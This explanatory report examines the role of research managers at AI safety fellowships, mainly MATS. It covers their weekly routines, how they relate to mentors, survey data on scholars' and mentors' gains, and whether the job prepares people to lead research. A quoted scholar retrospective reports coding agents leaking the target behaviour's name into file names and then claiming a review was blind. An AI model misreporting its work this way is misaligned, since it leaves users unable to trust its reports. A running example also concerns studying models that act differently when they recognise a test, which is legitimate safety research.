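# Research managers in AI safety fellowships and the path to team leadership

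## Fellowships, mentors and research managers

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually two to three months long, in which early-career researchers carry out a supervised project on reducing the risks of advanced AI. This report calls these researchers scholars, though some programmes call them fellows, participants or mentees. Each scholar has a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises the content of the research, usually while working at an AI company, a university or a safety organisation. Several programmes also employ research managers, who support scholars' planning, progress, wellbeing and careers and keep mentors informed, usually without setting the direction of the research.

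MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the largest of these fellowships, according to its co-founder Ryan Kidd. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) draws on the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale cohort, which had 31 scholars and 7 mentors. Its *Summer 2026* lists 120 scholars and 100 mentors for the summer 2026 cohort, the biggest so far. MATS counted 631 alumni by August 2026, and in November 2026 its staff page described 28 people as research managers.

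The main phase is full-time and takes place mostly in Berkeley and London. The latest round ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, *Autumn 2026*), and the next will run for twelve. Scholars get a stipend, housing, meals and a computing budget. They traditionally write a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply to continue their projects more independently in an optional extension of six to twelve months. MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. MATS (2026) estimated that the extension makes up about 60% of the time scholars spend in the programme.

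### Who decides what

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a scholar joins a project on whether AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The mentor proposed the question. At their weekly meeting, the mentor looks at the first results, points out that two explanations fit them equally well, and agrees with the scholar on an experiment to tell them apart. The scholar writes the code, runs the experiment and makes the small decisions along the way.

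On another day the scholar spends half an hour with the research manager. The manager learns that the scholar has four more experiments planned, has slept badly, and has spent a week on a chart the mentor never asked for. The manager asks which of the four experiments could change the conclusion, helps the scholar turn the uncertainty into one question for the mentor, and follows up on the extra computing budget. The manager may well say that an experiment looks uninformative, but the scholar and the mentor still decide whether to run it.

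Research managers differ slightly on how to divide the work between themselves and mentors. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a manager in the London office, makes the sharpest division, limiting the mentor's meetings to the research and giving the manager "literally everything else". Cameron Holmes, who also managed research in London, is less strict in *About my Job*. Holmes leaves most research supervision to mentors but occasionally offers some, especially during the extension, and makes a point of challenging a scholar's theory of change, the account of how the research would lead to its intended outcome. Jeffrey Heninger, a former plasma physicist who manages research at MATS, places the job between researcher and tutor, with the manager involved in many projects but not the main person driving any of them.

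Mentors make most of the formal decisions. They rank the applicants they want, and MATS matches those rankings with the applicants' own. How much choice a scholar then has over the project depends largely on the stream, MATS's term for a research agenda with one or more mentors. In the autumn 2026 stream on defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and let the scholar choose the tactics. One biosecurity mentor offers wide latitude, subject to the mentor's agreement. In the stream run by Anthropic's researchers, both mentors and scholars can pitch projects, and scholars have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. A primary mentor is then the main decision-maker on the project's milestones. To select scholars for the extension, MATS relies on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the scholar's written plan and final presentation.

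The scholar's own research manager has no vote in any of these procedures. Managers can have influence elsewhere in the programme (Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, has helped run mentor selection), but they influence a scholar's project through advice.

### Other jobs with the same title

In universities, "research manager" usually means something else. The European Commission's competence framework for research managers, launched in January 2025 as EARMA's *European Commission launched RM Comp* (2025) reported, covers a profession that runs from grant offices to technology transfer. University College Cork's *Results & RM Comp* includes officers who handle funding before and after an award, contract and compliance managers, data stewards, ethics advisers and financial managers in its long list of posts. The professional development framework of ARMA, the British association for research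 managers and administrators, is similarly broad, with pathways for funding, governance, impact and research systems.

The European definition of research managers, as people who "enable, facilitate and support" research, is broad enough to include a MATS manager. But a MATS manager's daily work has little in common with that of a university contracts officer, who serves an institution and may never discuss an experiment. Filan estimates that a MATS manager supports about six scholars, and the manager meets most of them every week to discuss their individual projects.

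The title can also refer to people with more authority over research than a MATS manager has. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses it for staff who prioritise projects within an institution, coordinate research and raise funds. Its *Research management* adds that such managers sometimes help to set an organisation's strategy, usually when they have been researchers themselves. Elsewhere, a "research manager" is someone who manages researchers directly. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders*, for example, discusses technical managers who burden their staff with daily reports. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* sensibly warns readers to check what the work involves before taking the job.

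Because titles are used so loosely, it is safer to define leadership by what a person does. A research lead chooses the direction of a project or team, allocates the work, and is responsible for the people and the results. If others report to them, they are a team lead. A scholar who picks the question for a solo project and takes responsibility for the findings already leads research on a small scale. A senior research manager at MATS is harder to classify. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) describes the senior post as leading one to four other research managers, so it does involve managing people. But mentors still direct the research those managers support, so the post does not make its holder a research lead.

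### Two shortages

The question matters now because AI safety organisations have more promising juniors than they can supervise. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said technical organisations were constrained mainly by a lack of senior people who can supervise and mentor others. A senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and more funding does not raise that limit. So organisations hire very selectively, looking for people who can set their own agenda and contribute with little oversight. They trust the word of a colleague who has worked with the candidate far more than credentials or interviews.

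This is an account of impressions, and Teichman presents it that way, with no counts of how many interviewees said what. MATS chose the organisations, spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, and has an obvious interest in the pipeline it was asking about. Supervision was not the only constraint, either: some large organisations had room for more people but could not get the headcount approved. Still, the main finding fits the numbers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people have written on hiring in the field, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. MATS's own growth shows how many mentors a fellowship can use. It had more than four scholars for every mentor in 2022 and little more than one in summer 2026. (The ratio is crude, since some projects have several mentors, while the interpretability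 researcher Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS scholars.)

The interviewees also expected that within two to five years, automation would reduce demand for juniors who mainly carry out other people's ideas, and research taste would matter more. Research taste is judgement about which questions to pursue, how to test them and when to stop. Teichman calls it perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the most elusive.

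Research managers are in short supply too, but for different reasons. 80,000 Hours spoke to Kidd and reported in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) that research management seemed to be a substantial bottleneck. The job calls for strong interpersonal skills, management experience and some familiarity with AI safety research, and the people who care most about the field generally want to do research rather than manage it. Kidd runs an organisation that hires research managers, so the report partly reflects one employer's own vacancies, but 80,000 Hours said other leaders had told it similar things.

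The shortage of research managers is separate from the shortage of people who can set a research agenda, though *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* blurs the two by counting research managers among the senior researchers who could mentor juniors. According to 80,000 Hours, a good research manager need not be a strong researcher, and it suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. MATS asks for two to five years' experience in any mix of fields that includes project management, policy work and mentoring, and its current managers include a former diplomat, an actuary and a data analyst from a baseball team. Filan, Heninger and their former colleague Avery Griffin insist, however, that friendliness without any technical background is not enough. Even on their view, the job does not require someone who could set a research agenda, which is the kind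 of person the organisations in Teichman's interviews could not find.

Hiring more research managers can therefore ease the shortage of supervisors only indirectly. Filan argues that if a manager takes over planning, morale and logistics, a mentor can spend scarce hours on the research and perhaps accept another scholar. The number of mentors would grow only if scholars or managers became research leads themselves.

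### Two claims and the evidence for them

One claim is that support from a research manager helps scholars lead their own projects sooner. The other is that working as a research manager prepares people to lead research teams. Either could be true without the other, since a manager might be excellent at developing future research leads but never become one.

The evidence on these claims falls into four levels of very different strength. The weakest is satisfaction, meaning whether people liked the support and would recommend it. Scholars rated a recent MATS programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, but they were rating the mentors, the housing and the company of their peers as well as the research managers.

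Reported productivity is a somewhat better measure. Filan cites scholars' average estimate that research management helped them get 18% more done, and thinks it plausible but not obvious that the number can be taken at face value. Scholars have to guess how much they would have done in the same months without a manager. Getting further with a project that a mentor chose is also weak evidence that the scholar could have chosen a good one.

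Independence is more relevant. An independent scholar can find a worthwhile question, scope it and change course without constant guidance. This is hard to observe during a fellowship. Some of Teichman's interviewees complained that three-month projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A good research manager could make this harder still, because a scholar who meets every deadline with weekly check-ins has not yet shown that they can do so without them. This makes the extension, when mentors step back, particularly interesting.

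The strongest evidence of leadership is that someone holds a post in which they choose the direction and answer for the results. This evidence comes late in a career, and it does not show what led the person there. MATS selects scholars for their promise, and some would have led teams anyway. The same problem arises with the managers, because several of those on MATS's staff page had led research or engineering teams before they joined. If one of them goes on to lead another team, the years at MATS may have had little to do with it.

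## What a MATS research manager does in a week

Whether the job can prepare anyone to lead depends on how managers spend their time. The fullest public description of that is Cameron Holmes's *About my Job*. Holmes spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services, joined MATS's London office at the start of 2025, and wrote the piece while preparing to leave. It draws mostly on the extension phase, and Holmes warns that the main programme in Berkeley may work differently. Accounts from other managers and a scholar from early 2026, along with MATS's job descriptions, help correct for that.

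### One scholar's week

The scholar from the earlier example, who is studying whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, might meet the research manager for about 30 minutes on Tuesday and the mentor on Thursday.

The manager starts by asking how the work is going and how the scholar is. Neither answer is always reliable. Avery Griffin, a MATS scholar who became a manager there, wrote about the job with Filan and Heninger in a joint account for MATS. Griffin considers it a rare skill to find out in half an hour how someone is really doing, including what they are thinking about but not mentioning. There can be plenty to find. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a scholar from the January to March 2026 cohort estimates that most participants worked ten to twelve hours on weekdays, and several more at the weekend. (The scholar found this surprisingly sustainable.)

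The scholar then describes the latest results and the next planned experiments, and the manager looks for weaknesses in the plan. Suppose the scholar has found that one model refuses more harmful requests when the prompt looks like a test, and now wants to repeat the experiment on ten more models. The manager asks what the scholar would conclude if all ten did the same. If both explanations the mentor raised would still fit, the scholar should first run the experiment that distinguishes between them. A manager can ask this without knowing how to run either experiment. Holmes similarly says that when discussing "The Project With Alice" in the abstract, a few questions about priorities, collaborators or uncertainties can help a scholar even if the manager has only a rough idea of the technical content.

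They agree on goals for the coming week. For scholars who want closer accountability, Holmes also offers short daily meetings or written updates.

The last item is the mentor meeting. In its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS promises scholars at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, written by a London manager, gives the default as 30 minutes, which would give some scholars as much scheduled time with their manager as with their mentor. Either way, the time is easy to waste. The scholar might arrive on Tuesday with eleven charts to show and leave with one question that only the mentor can answer, such as whether there is a third explanation nobody has considered.

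Team Shard, the stream run by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, held its mentor meeting on Thursdays. Scholars had just under an hour to present the week's experiments and plan the next ones. The scholar who wrote the retrospective valued these meetings highly but sometimes learned there that a full day's work could never have succeeded. A research manager who challenges the plan on Tuesday could prevent some of that wasted work, but only if they can recognise the mistake.

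The manager spends about an hour per scholar on follow-up after the meeting, a workload Holmes calls "lumpy". In a quiet week, the manager may tidy some notes and deal with a question about reimbursement. In a busy one, the manager comments on a full draft of a paper, reads an application for a job, a grant or a PhD, or holds a mock interview. The work also increases around the programme's two milestones, the research plan and the symposium. MATS told applicants in January 2026 that managers could also help with conference submissions and publication. The manager also advocates for the scholar within MATS, for instance when a project outgrows its computing budget. Projects can easily exceed this budget, which was $1,000 per scholar per week in early 2026. The scholar in Team Shard and a teammate ended up requesting another $3,000.

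Other staff handle some of this work. MATS has community managers for wellbeing and social events, a computing team, and an operations team that scholars can reach through a single form for things like requesting a different monitor or reporting a leak. For many practical problems, the manager only has to know where to send the scholar.

Scholars vary a lot in how much other support they use. Heninger describes some who want to get deep into the details of their topic, others who mainly need help scheduling their tasks, and others who need someone to talk to about the strain of an intensive programme. Holmes found that with some scholars, the relationship never grew beyond a brief weekly check on progress.

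By Holmes's estimates, each scholar takes about an hour and a half of a manager's week, so the six scholars Filan assumes would take nine hours. MATS also plans for heavier loads. According to its March 2026 job description, *Senior Research Manager*, a senior manager starts with a team of three or four managers, who together support roughly 20 to 64 scholars, depending on how much help the scholars and their mentors need. If four managers shared 64 scholars equally, each would have 16 and spend 24 hours a week on them at the same rate. A manager with that many scholars would probably have to choose which drafts to read.

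Managers spend the rest of the 40-hour week working with mentors and on internal MATS projects, which they take on according to their strengths. Holmes planned events, looked for new office space, drafted policies and set up a catering system. By the end, Holmes was a senior manager with other managers to look after, and spent less than half the week on direct research management.

### What managers do for mentors

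MATS's research managers meet most scholars and most mentors every week. The scholar in Team Shard came to see MATS as a kind of broker between independent mentors and independent scholars, and the research manager as the person who represented MATS when the two had something to sort out.

Holmes regularly condenses the notes from the scholar's meeting into a progress summary for the mentor, leaving out anything sensitive. In the running example, the mentor would read that the first experiment is finished, that the second is waiting for computing budget, and that the scholar wants advice on the two explanations, but not that the scholar is sleeping badly or has begun to doubt whether research is the right career.

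Scholars have good reason to want that filter. Admission to the extension depends partly on the mentor's endorsement, and the scholar's retrospective advises newcomers to concentrate on earning a good reference from their mentor rather than apply for jobs during the main programme. A scholar who depends that much on the mentor's opinion may hesitate to tell the mentor they are stuck, and it is easier to tell a manager, who has no vote on the extension.

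Managers also help mentors plan the stream's milestones, help scholars prepare demonstrations of their results, and run or join project management sessions. Some help mentors manage people, which not every good researcher has done.

A manager can also give early warning of problems. A mentor who sees a scholar once a week, mostly through results, may take a while to notice that a project has stalled or that two collaborators have stopped talking. At MATS, a senior manager meets each research manager every week to review the scholars' progress, and also meets weekly with the research director or the London director to discuss the scholars and projects at risk and ask for resources. Senior managers are supposed to report conflicts between researchers promptly to the head of the community team. In London, Holmes also ran a weekly session in which managers discussed difficult cases with the names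 removed.

This routine is slightly awkward for the manager. Holmes regards the scholars as the manager's core responsibility, and the job only works if they speak openly. But the London manager says the meetings are also meant to help MATS track how engaged its scholars are. If a scholar admits to having done nothing for three weeks, the admission may stay out of the mentor's summary, but the research manager's own manager will still ask about stalled projects. Research managers who want to hear about such problems early would do well to explain at the start what they keep confidential.

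### Fifteen skill points

Managers at MATS have used an exercise borrowed from role-playing games to think about their strengths. Each manager divides 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave six to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching.

Project management means planning the research, setting weekly goals and checking on them. Research supervision means commenting on experiments, on whether a direction is workable, and on whether it serves the aims of AI safety. Holmes's list of services groups people management with life coaching, and covers wellbeing, longer-term goals and obstacles to a productive day. An even split of the 15 points would put just under four on each skill, and people management is the only skill clearly above that in Holmes's profile. The exercise shows only which skills managers think they are better and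 worse at, not how good they are, since a novice and a veteran both get 15 points.

Holmes reports that other managers divided their points very differently, which is plausible given their backgrounds. MATS's staff page describes one manager with a doctorate in deep reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error) and 18 years as a software developer, who gives technical guidance across several research areas. Another is a lawyer who ran an organisation lobbying Congress for AI safety legislation and particularly enjoys helping with policy research. A third has worked as a machine learning engineer while coaching people on personal development since 2017. The manager for Team Shard had been a software engineer and a productivity coach, which may explain why the scholar there recommends thinking of managers as life coaches with research specialisations rather than as ordinary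 managers. A scholar who worked with the reinforcement learning specialist might have described the job differently.

MATS hires for this variety, and its job description, updated in October 2026, invites candidates with expertise in theory, engineering, management or communication. A manager strong in theory comments on the direction of the research and how it might have an impact. An engineer helps scholars write better research code and builds tools for MATS, while a communication specialist helps scholars present their findings to influential audiences. The management specialism, with its emphasis on structure, accountability and support for mentors, is the closest to Holmes's profile.

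A manager's skills will sometimes be a poor match for what a scholar needs. A former actuary may be good at planning but can give only limited help to a scholar whose code keeps failing. Holmes thinks that much of the skill is knowing your own strengths and quickly finding where they overlap with the scholar's needs. Where they don't, another manager can sometimes help, for example by reviewing code.

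### How much technical knowledge the job needs

The managers disagree about how technical they have to be. Holmes often found a deep understanding of a scholar's work unnecessary. Filan, Heninger and Griffin write that managers need relevant domain knowledge and research experience to give helpful feedback, and that many have advanced degrees in computer science, physics, applied mathematics or a similarly technical field. The London manager is furthest from this view, arguing that people can learn about AI safety but that the wish to help others seems innate.

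Some of this disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. When a reader asked what prospective managers should check about themselves, Holmes named a broad understanding of the research landscape and an interest in keeping up with it. A manager should be able to tell where a project fits among the others, even without being able to do the work. This knowledge can save weeks. The scholar in Team Shard escaped two dead ends because other scholars happened to mention over dinner that someone was already working on the idea. A manager who follows many projects could pass on similar news without understanding any of them in depth.

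Research experience doesn't have to come from AI. At least a dozen of the managers on MATS's staff page have doctorates, several in machine learning and others in marine science, nanotechnology and neuroscience. Someone with a marine science doctorate has probably had to decide whether to repeat a failed experiment, and can recognise a scholar who is avoiding that decision.

There is still a difference in feedback on the details. The retrospective gives an example, though its author was writing about coding agents, not managers. The scholar would ask an agent to arrange a blind review of two datasets, in which a second agent had to identify the behaviour the examples shared. The first agent often put the name of the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. A manager who asked whether the review was blind would have got a confident yes. To catch the mistake,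 someone had to look at the files and understand why the name mattered.

Filan, Heninger and Griffin have the better argument about work like this. But catching such mistakes is largely the mentor's job, and a manager with a dozen scholars in several fields could not check everyone's files. MATS's hiring criteria are closer to Holmes's view. The essential requirements include a degree in science or social science, or equivalent experience, and familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety. Technical research is only one of six kinds of experience that count. A doctorate and deep familiarity with some part of the field are desirable but not required.

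All of them argue from their own experience, and none compares how scholars did under more and less technical managers. They also tend to value what they brought to the job. Holmes came from product management and puts people first. Filan did doctoral research in AI at Berkeley. The London manager, who doesn't enjoy doing research, thinks a manager doesn't need to want to do it. A manager probably needs enough research experience to tell a good answer from an evasive one, and deeper knowledge for some scholars and some weeks.

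### Where the job resembles leadership

Holmes describes the approach as a mixture of servant leadership (leading by helping others do their work) and radical candour (criticising people directly because you care how they do). Candour came less naturally, but Holmes decided that a manager who defers too much fails the scholar, and made a conscious effort to push back on scholars' plans and conclusions. Too much encouragement and too little criticism early in a project can lead a scholar to run uninformative experiments.

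The project's direction is also still open in the early weeks. Team Shard spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring ideas and running small tests before committing to a project, but the scholar had the impression that most teams looked at one or two projects for two weeks at most. A manager who doubts the theory of change therefore has perhaps two or three meetings to raise those doubts while changing direction still takes little work. In the example, the manager might ask who would do anything differently after learning that models behave better when they recognise a test. If the scholar answers that developers would redesign their safety tests, the manager can ask whether any developer has shown interest, and whether the planned experiments would show developers what to change.

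A research lead asks the same questions, but can also act on the answers. A manager who becomes convinced that the project is a dead end can try to persuade the scholar, help the scholar raise it with the mentor, or tell a senior manager that the project is at risk, but cannot stop the project or move the scholar to a better one. MATS's job description makes the role sound more forceful, with managers who "drive" projects from conception to completion and lead research meetings. Heninger's comparison with a tutor is probably closer to ordinary practice, and the same job description also mentions managers joining a research team in a supporting role.

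Prioritising works in much the same way. The manager in the example helped the scholar to put one experiment ahead of ten others, which is useful practice for something team leads do constantly. But a team lead also has to decide which of several people gets the interesting problem and which project loses its funding, and then live with the result. A research manager makes few such decisions about research, and the credit and blame for a paper fall mainly on the scholar and the mentor. However, Filan is a co-author on one scholar's paper, and MATS mentions other managers who have been credited as co-authors.

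Managers may get their most realistic practice from handling conflict. The London manager counts helping scholars with interpersonal conflicts as part of the job. Suppose a scholar and a collaborator both expect to be first author. The manager can talk to each of them separately, find out whether the quarrel is about authorship or about who did the work, and get them to raise it with the mentor before the draft is finished. Neither scholars nor mentors report to the manager, so the manager can't settle the dispute by giving an order and needs the two to be willing to listen.

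## What MATS scholars and mentors said they gained

Until late 2023, MATS had Scholar Support instead of research managers. This was optional one-to-one coaching on research planning, careers, productivity and communication. Five coaches ran it in summer 2023, and 49 of that cohort's 60 scholars booked at least one meeting during the eight-week programme. Ten scholars used half of the 160 hours of coaching, about eight hours each, while the other 39 averaged about two.

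MATS surveyed its scholars just before and just after it replaced this coaching with research management, and asked several of the same questions both times. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported the later results, along with answers from mentors, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Together, the two surveys are the most detailed public evidence on what research managers achieve, though all of it comes from people estimating their own gains.

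### From coaching on request to a weekly report

Scholar Support coaches normally met only with scholars and MATS's leadership. MATS deliberately kept the coaches apart from anyone who evaluated scholars, including mentors. A scholar counting on a mentor's endorsement, for the extension or possibly for outside funding, could therefore admit a problem to a coach without the mentor hearing of it.

Because of this separation, the coach knew the mentor's priorities only as the scholar understood them, and those priorities could change halfway through a project. The mentor learned nothing from the coach. Two scholars with the same mentor could also have different coaches. If both scholars misunderstood what the mentor wanted, nobody would see the pattern, because each coach would hear from only one of them. By the end of the summer, the coaching team suspected that strict confidentiality was making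 them less useful.

That autumn, MATS's programme coordinator in London tried an alternative with Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher whose scholars were in the extension phase. In a mandatory weekly check-in, each scholar answered questions about how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, whether their computing needs had changed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The coordinator condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez.

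The check-ins dealt much more closely with the research than Scholar Support had, which emphasized time management and accountability. One person also met with all of Perez's scholars and could notice when several had the same problem. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished they had started earlier. This feedback came from only one mentor, who had agreed to try the idea, but it persuaded MATS to make research management its main form of individual support that winter.

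The winter version was less strict than the pilot. MATS offered research management by default, but some mentors had no research manager. Of the scholars who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. A manager who had written reports for Perez thought the new system worked better because managers reached every scholar in a stream instead of waiting for scholars to come to them with a problem. Scholars also no longer had to worry about how asking for help would look.

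### What scholars gave up

In exchange, scholars lost some confidentiality. MATS intended managers to share information with mentors only with the scholar's consent, and the manager who wrote to Perez used to let scholars edit the reports first. In a later version of this compromise, described in *About my Job*, Holmes routinely removes anything sensitive from the notes. MATS kept a stricter separation for its community manager, who handled conflicts and emotional support. But 67% of the winter scholars met the community manager just once, so most of them did not use this support regularly.

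Scholars and mentors valued different things about the new arrangement. One scholar said the greatest benefit was having someone they could safely talk to about dilemmas and confusions. One mentor liked getting updates from a second person, in case the scholar had left out something important. These two benefits can conflict, because the scholar may have left it out on purpose. Asking for the scholar's consent helps, but it is hard to refuse when the report is going to the mentor, who will decide whether to endorse the scholar for the extension. A cautious scholar may tell the manager less. Surveys are bad at detecting this, so the drawback of the change is harder to see than the benefit.

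Information also went from scholars to mentors, which helped the scholars. One mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after scholars passed on feedback through the research manager. The last question in Perez's check-in served the same purpose by giving scholars a routine opportunity to criticise their mentor without raising the matter in person.

A reader of the winter retrospective suggested that scholars might gradually take over writing these updates, since researchers need to learn to report to the people above them. A MATS staff member agreed that the skill was very important but was reluctant to spend much of a ten-week programme on it when scholars were already short of time to finish their projects. The extension might be a better place for it. This makes sense if the aim is to finish the project, but less so if it is to produce research leads, who have to explain the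 state of a project to funders and colleagues themselves.

### Two cohorts compared

MATS asked both cohorts to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the support to future scholars. The net promoter score is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or below. MATS also asked scholars how many productive hours they had gained from their meetings, and how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as all the meetings together (the grant equivalent).

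| | Scholar Support, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of programme | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Met a coach or manager at least once | 49 of 60 scholars (82%) | 92% of survey respondents |
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |
| Net promoter score | 28 | 23 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 22 | 21 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 |
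| Grant equivalent, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 |
| Grant equivalent, median | $750 | $1,000 |

The results are very similar across the two cohorts, with the median scholar in each gaining one productive hour a week. The five-point fall in the net promoter score means very little. Judging by the winter totals, about 56 scholars answered these questions, so one scholar giving an 8 instead of a 9 lowers the score by almost two points.

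The timing of a survey can greatly affect its results. MATS borrowed some of its questions from *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review*, productivity coach Lynette Bye's evaluation of her own business. Her net promoter score was 36 in the surveys she gave clients during or at the end of coaching, and 9 in an annual survey she sent to her mailing list and some former clients.

The mean grant equivalent fell by more than half, but one scholar in the summer had valued the coaching at $40,000. Only about 30 people seem to have answered the summer question about hours. If a similar number answered the one about grants, the summer mean without the $40,000 answer would be roughly $2,450. The medians rose, which could mean that research management gave more scholars a modest benefit, while Scholar Support had given a lot to the few who used it heavily.

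Everyone who rated Scholar Support had chosen to book it, whereas in the winter, managers met scholars who might never have asked for help. One of them had plenty of research experience, was working alone and felt no need for a manager to stay on track. Including such scholars should lower the average rating. It didn't fall, so research management may well have been better than Scholar Support for the scholars who would have sought help anyway. But the cohorts also had different scholars, mentors and staff, and any of these differences could have affected the ratings.

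Grades provide a rough check that doesn't depend on scholars' opinions of their own progress. MATS alumni did most of the marking of research plans in the summer and all of it in the winter. The plans' average score was 74 out of 100 in the summer, and their median was 76 in the winter. Presentations averaged 86 both times. The new system produced no obvious jump in the quality of either. A smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed, since the graders changed and some of the summer scholars had neglected their plans because they already had funding or didn't want to continue.

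In the winter, the median scholar rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 8 out of 10, but described it as a small portion of the value of MATS. The median scholar called mentorship a significant portion, and 38% said it was the most valuable part. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, from September 2024, found similar priorities among alumni, 72% of whom described mentorship as a significant portion of the value or the most valuable part, while 82% said the same of their peers.

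Research managers may matter more when the mentor is less involved. Summer scholars who gave their mentor less credit for what they got out of MATS tended to report that coaching gained them more hours. A winter scholar whose mentor knew the project only at a high level got enough guidance from the research manager, another scholar and conversations with the rest of the cohort.

### Ten per cent or ten hours

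MATS also asked the winter scholars how much more they had accomplished because of research management. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 14%. Rocket and colleagues describe this question as functionally similar to the one about productive hours, but scholars' answers to the two differed widely.

If scholars worked 40 hours a week for the ten-week programme, the median of 10% would be 40 hours, but the median scholar reported gaining ten. The means don't match either, since 14% would be 56 hours and scholars reported an average of 21. Many scholars probably worked more than 40 hours a week, which would make the gap wider.

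Some of the gap may arise because not all hours at work are productive. Bye's clients began coaching with an average of 97 productive hours a month, or about 22 a week. If MATS scholars were similar, they had around 220 productive hours in the programme. Ten percent of that would be 22 hours, still more than twice what the median scholar reported.

The rest probably comes from scholars making better use of the same hours. In the running example, the manager advises the scholar not to test ten more models, and the scholar works just as long that week but on an experiment that can settle the question. The scholar could reasonably report that the meeting added no productive hours, and also that they accomplished 10% more over the whole programme. Bye's clients mentioned better prioritisation more than twice as often as working more, and Bye thinks most of coaching's benefit comes from prioritisation.

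The median scholar valued research management at the equivalent of a $1,000 grant, which fits the median answer of 10% better than the median answer of ten hours. The winter stipend was $30 an hour, or $12,000 for ten 40-hour weeks, so 10% of it is $1,200, while ten hours' pay is $300. The agreement could be a coincidence. The median answer to each question may come from a different person, and 10%, ten hours and $1,000 are all round numbers that people often give when guessing.

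MATS also didn't tell scholars whether to subtract the time they spent in meetings. Meetings at MATS now usually take half an hour a week, or five hours over ten weeks. A scholar who reported the median gain of ten hours without subtracting meeting time had a net gain of only five.

The dollar amounts need even more caution. Bye's clients said that four coaching sessions were worth a grant of $6,857 on average, but that they would have paid only $774 themselves, though fewer clients answered the question about paying. People may overstate a service's value when the grant is hypothetical. MATS published no figure for what scholars would have paid, so the grant equivalents are more useful for comparing cohorts than for putting a dollar value on a research manager.

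### What mentors gained

Mentors were slightly less enthusiastic than scholars. Their average likelihood of recommending research management was 7.7 out of 10, with a net promoter score of 7. The median mentor responses were that they accomplished 10% more (mean 12%), gained four productive hours over the programme (mean 8.9) and valued the support at $3,000 (mean $5,900). Only about 15 mentors answered these questions. All but one wanted to keep working with the same manager, and the other wanted to find out whether another manager's style would suit them better.

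The mentors' percentages and hours are easier to reconcile than the scholars'. If mentors were thinking only of their work for MATS, four hours is 10% of the 40 hours they would spend by working four hours a week for ten weeks. That workload is plausible for a mentor with one or two scholars, since the median scholar said their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them.

However, four hours is not enough to take on another scholar. At two hours a week, one more scholar would take up 20 hours of a mentor's time over the programme. The average mentor gained less than half of that and the median mentor a fifth. This weakens the argument that research managers let mentors supervise more people, at least for that winter's managers and mentors. MATS was also short of money at the time, and most mentors got fewer scholars than they had asked for. Mentors probably spent the time they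 saved on their own research instead. In the same survey, 95% of mentors said that an additional scholar would have slowed down their own projects.

Individual mentors described larger benefits. One, who was short of time, could concentrate on the content of MATS's reports because the manager knew how they should look. The manager also passed on small doubts and signs of dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all. The mentor could then deal with them at the next meeting. Another mentor said the manager had given the scholars' projects a structure that the mentor had neither the time nor quite the ability to provide.

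Mentors also had criticisms. Of those with a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. That is only about six people, but they had just watched a manager work with their scholars. Their criticism supports Filan, Heninger and Griffin, who disagree with Holmes about how technical the job is. One mentor wished the manager had asked more often for feedback on the scholars, and another had a manager who couldn't answer the scholar's questions about applying for the extension.

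MATS responded in 2024 by promising to make research experience a key factor in hiring research managers, and it planned to hire three or four more for that summer. Its current job description still does not require a research background. MATS may give research experience more weight when choosing between applicants, or it may have decided that a larger team needs a wider mix of skills.

### Whether mentors could have done it themselves

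A research manager adds less if the mentor would have given the same help. MATS asked the summer scholars how much of the value of Scholar Support their mentor could have provided with enough time. Half said some of it, 35% said little or none, and 15% said nearly all. MATS also asked whether mentors would have spent more time with scholars who requested it, and 55% answered "probably not" or "definitely not".

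In the winter, MATS asked scholars to assume that their mentor had as much extra time for them as their research manager had spent. Only 7% thought their mentor could have provided better support and probably or certainly would have. MATS asked mentors similar questions, and all of them agreed that they could have provided some of the value. But 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time, 36% said they probably would have, and 7% were almost certain they would have. These percentages would fit 14 respondents, split eight, five and one.

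Without research managers, perhaps four mentors in ten would have given some of the same help if asked. Their scholars would have lost less than the survey figures suggest, and the mentors would have lost more time. Adding the scholars' gains to the mentors' would therefore count some of the benefit twice. If a manager spends an hour on a conversation that the mentor would otherwise have had, the benefit is either the mentor's free hour or the scholar's conversation, but not both in full.

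Rocket and colleagues argue that research managers are worthwhile even when mentors would do the same work if asked. A manager can meet a scholar in person when the mentor is remote, and if every scholar asked for more of their mentor's time, some mentors would have to take fewer scholars. The best argument they give is that scholars are often reluctant to ask because they don't want to look weak in front of their mentor, which is also why they once needed a confidential coach. These scholars don't benefit from a mentor's willingness to help, but they still have a meeting with their manager the next week.

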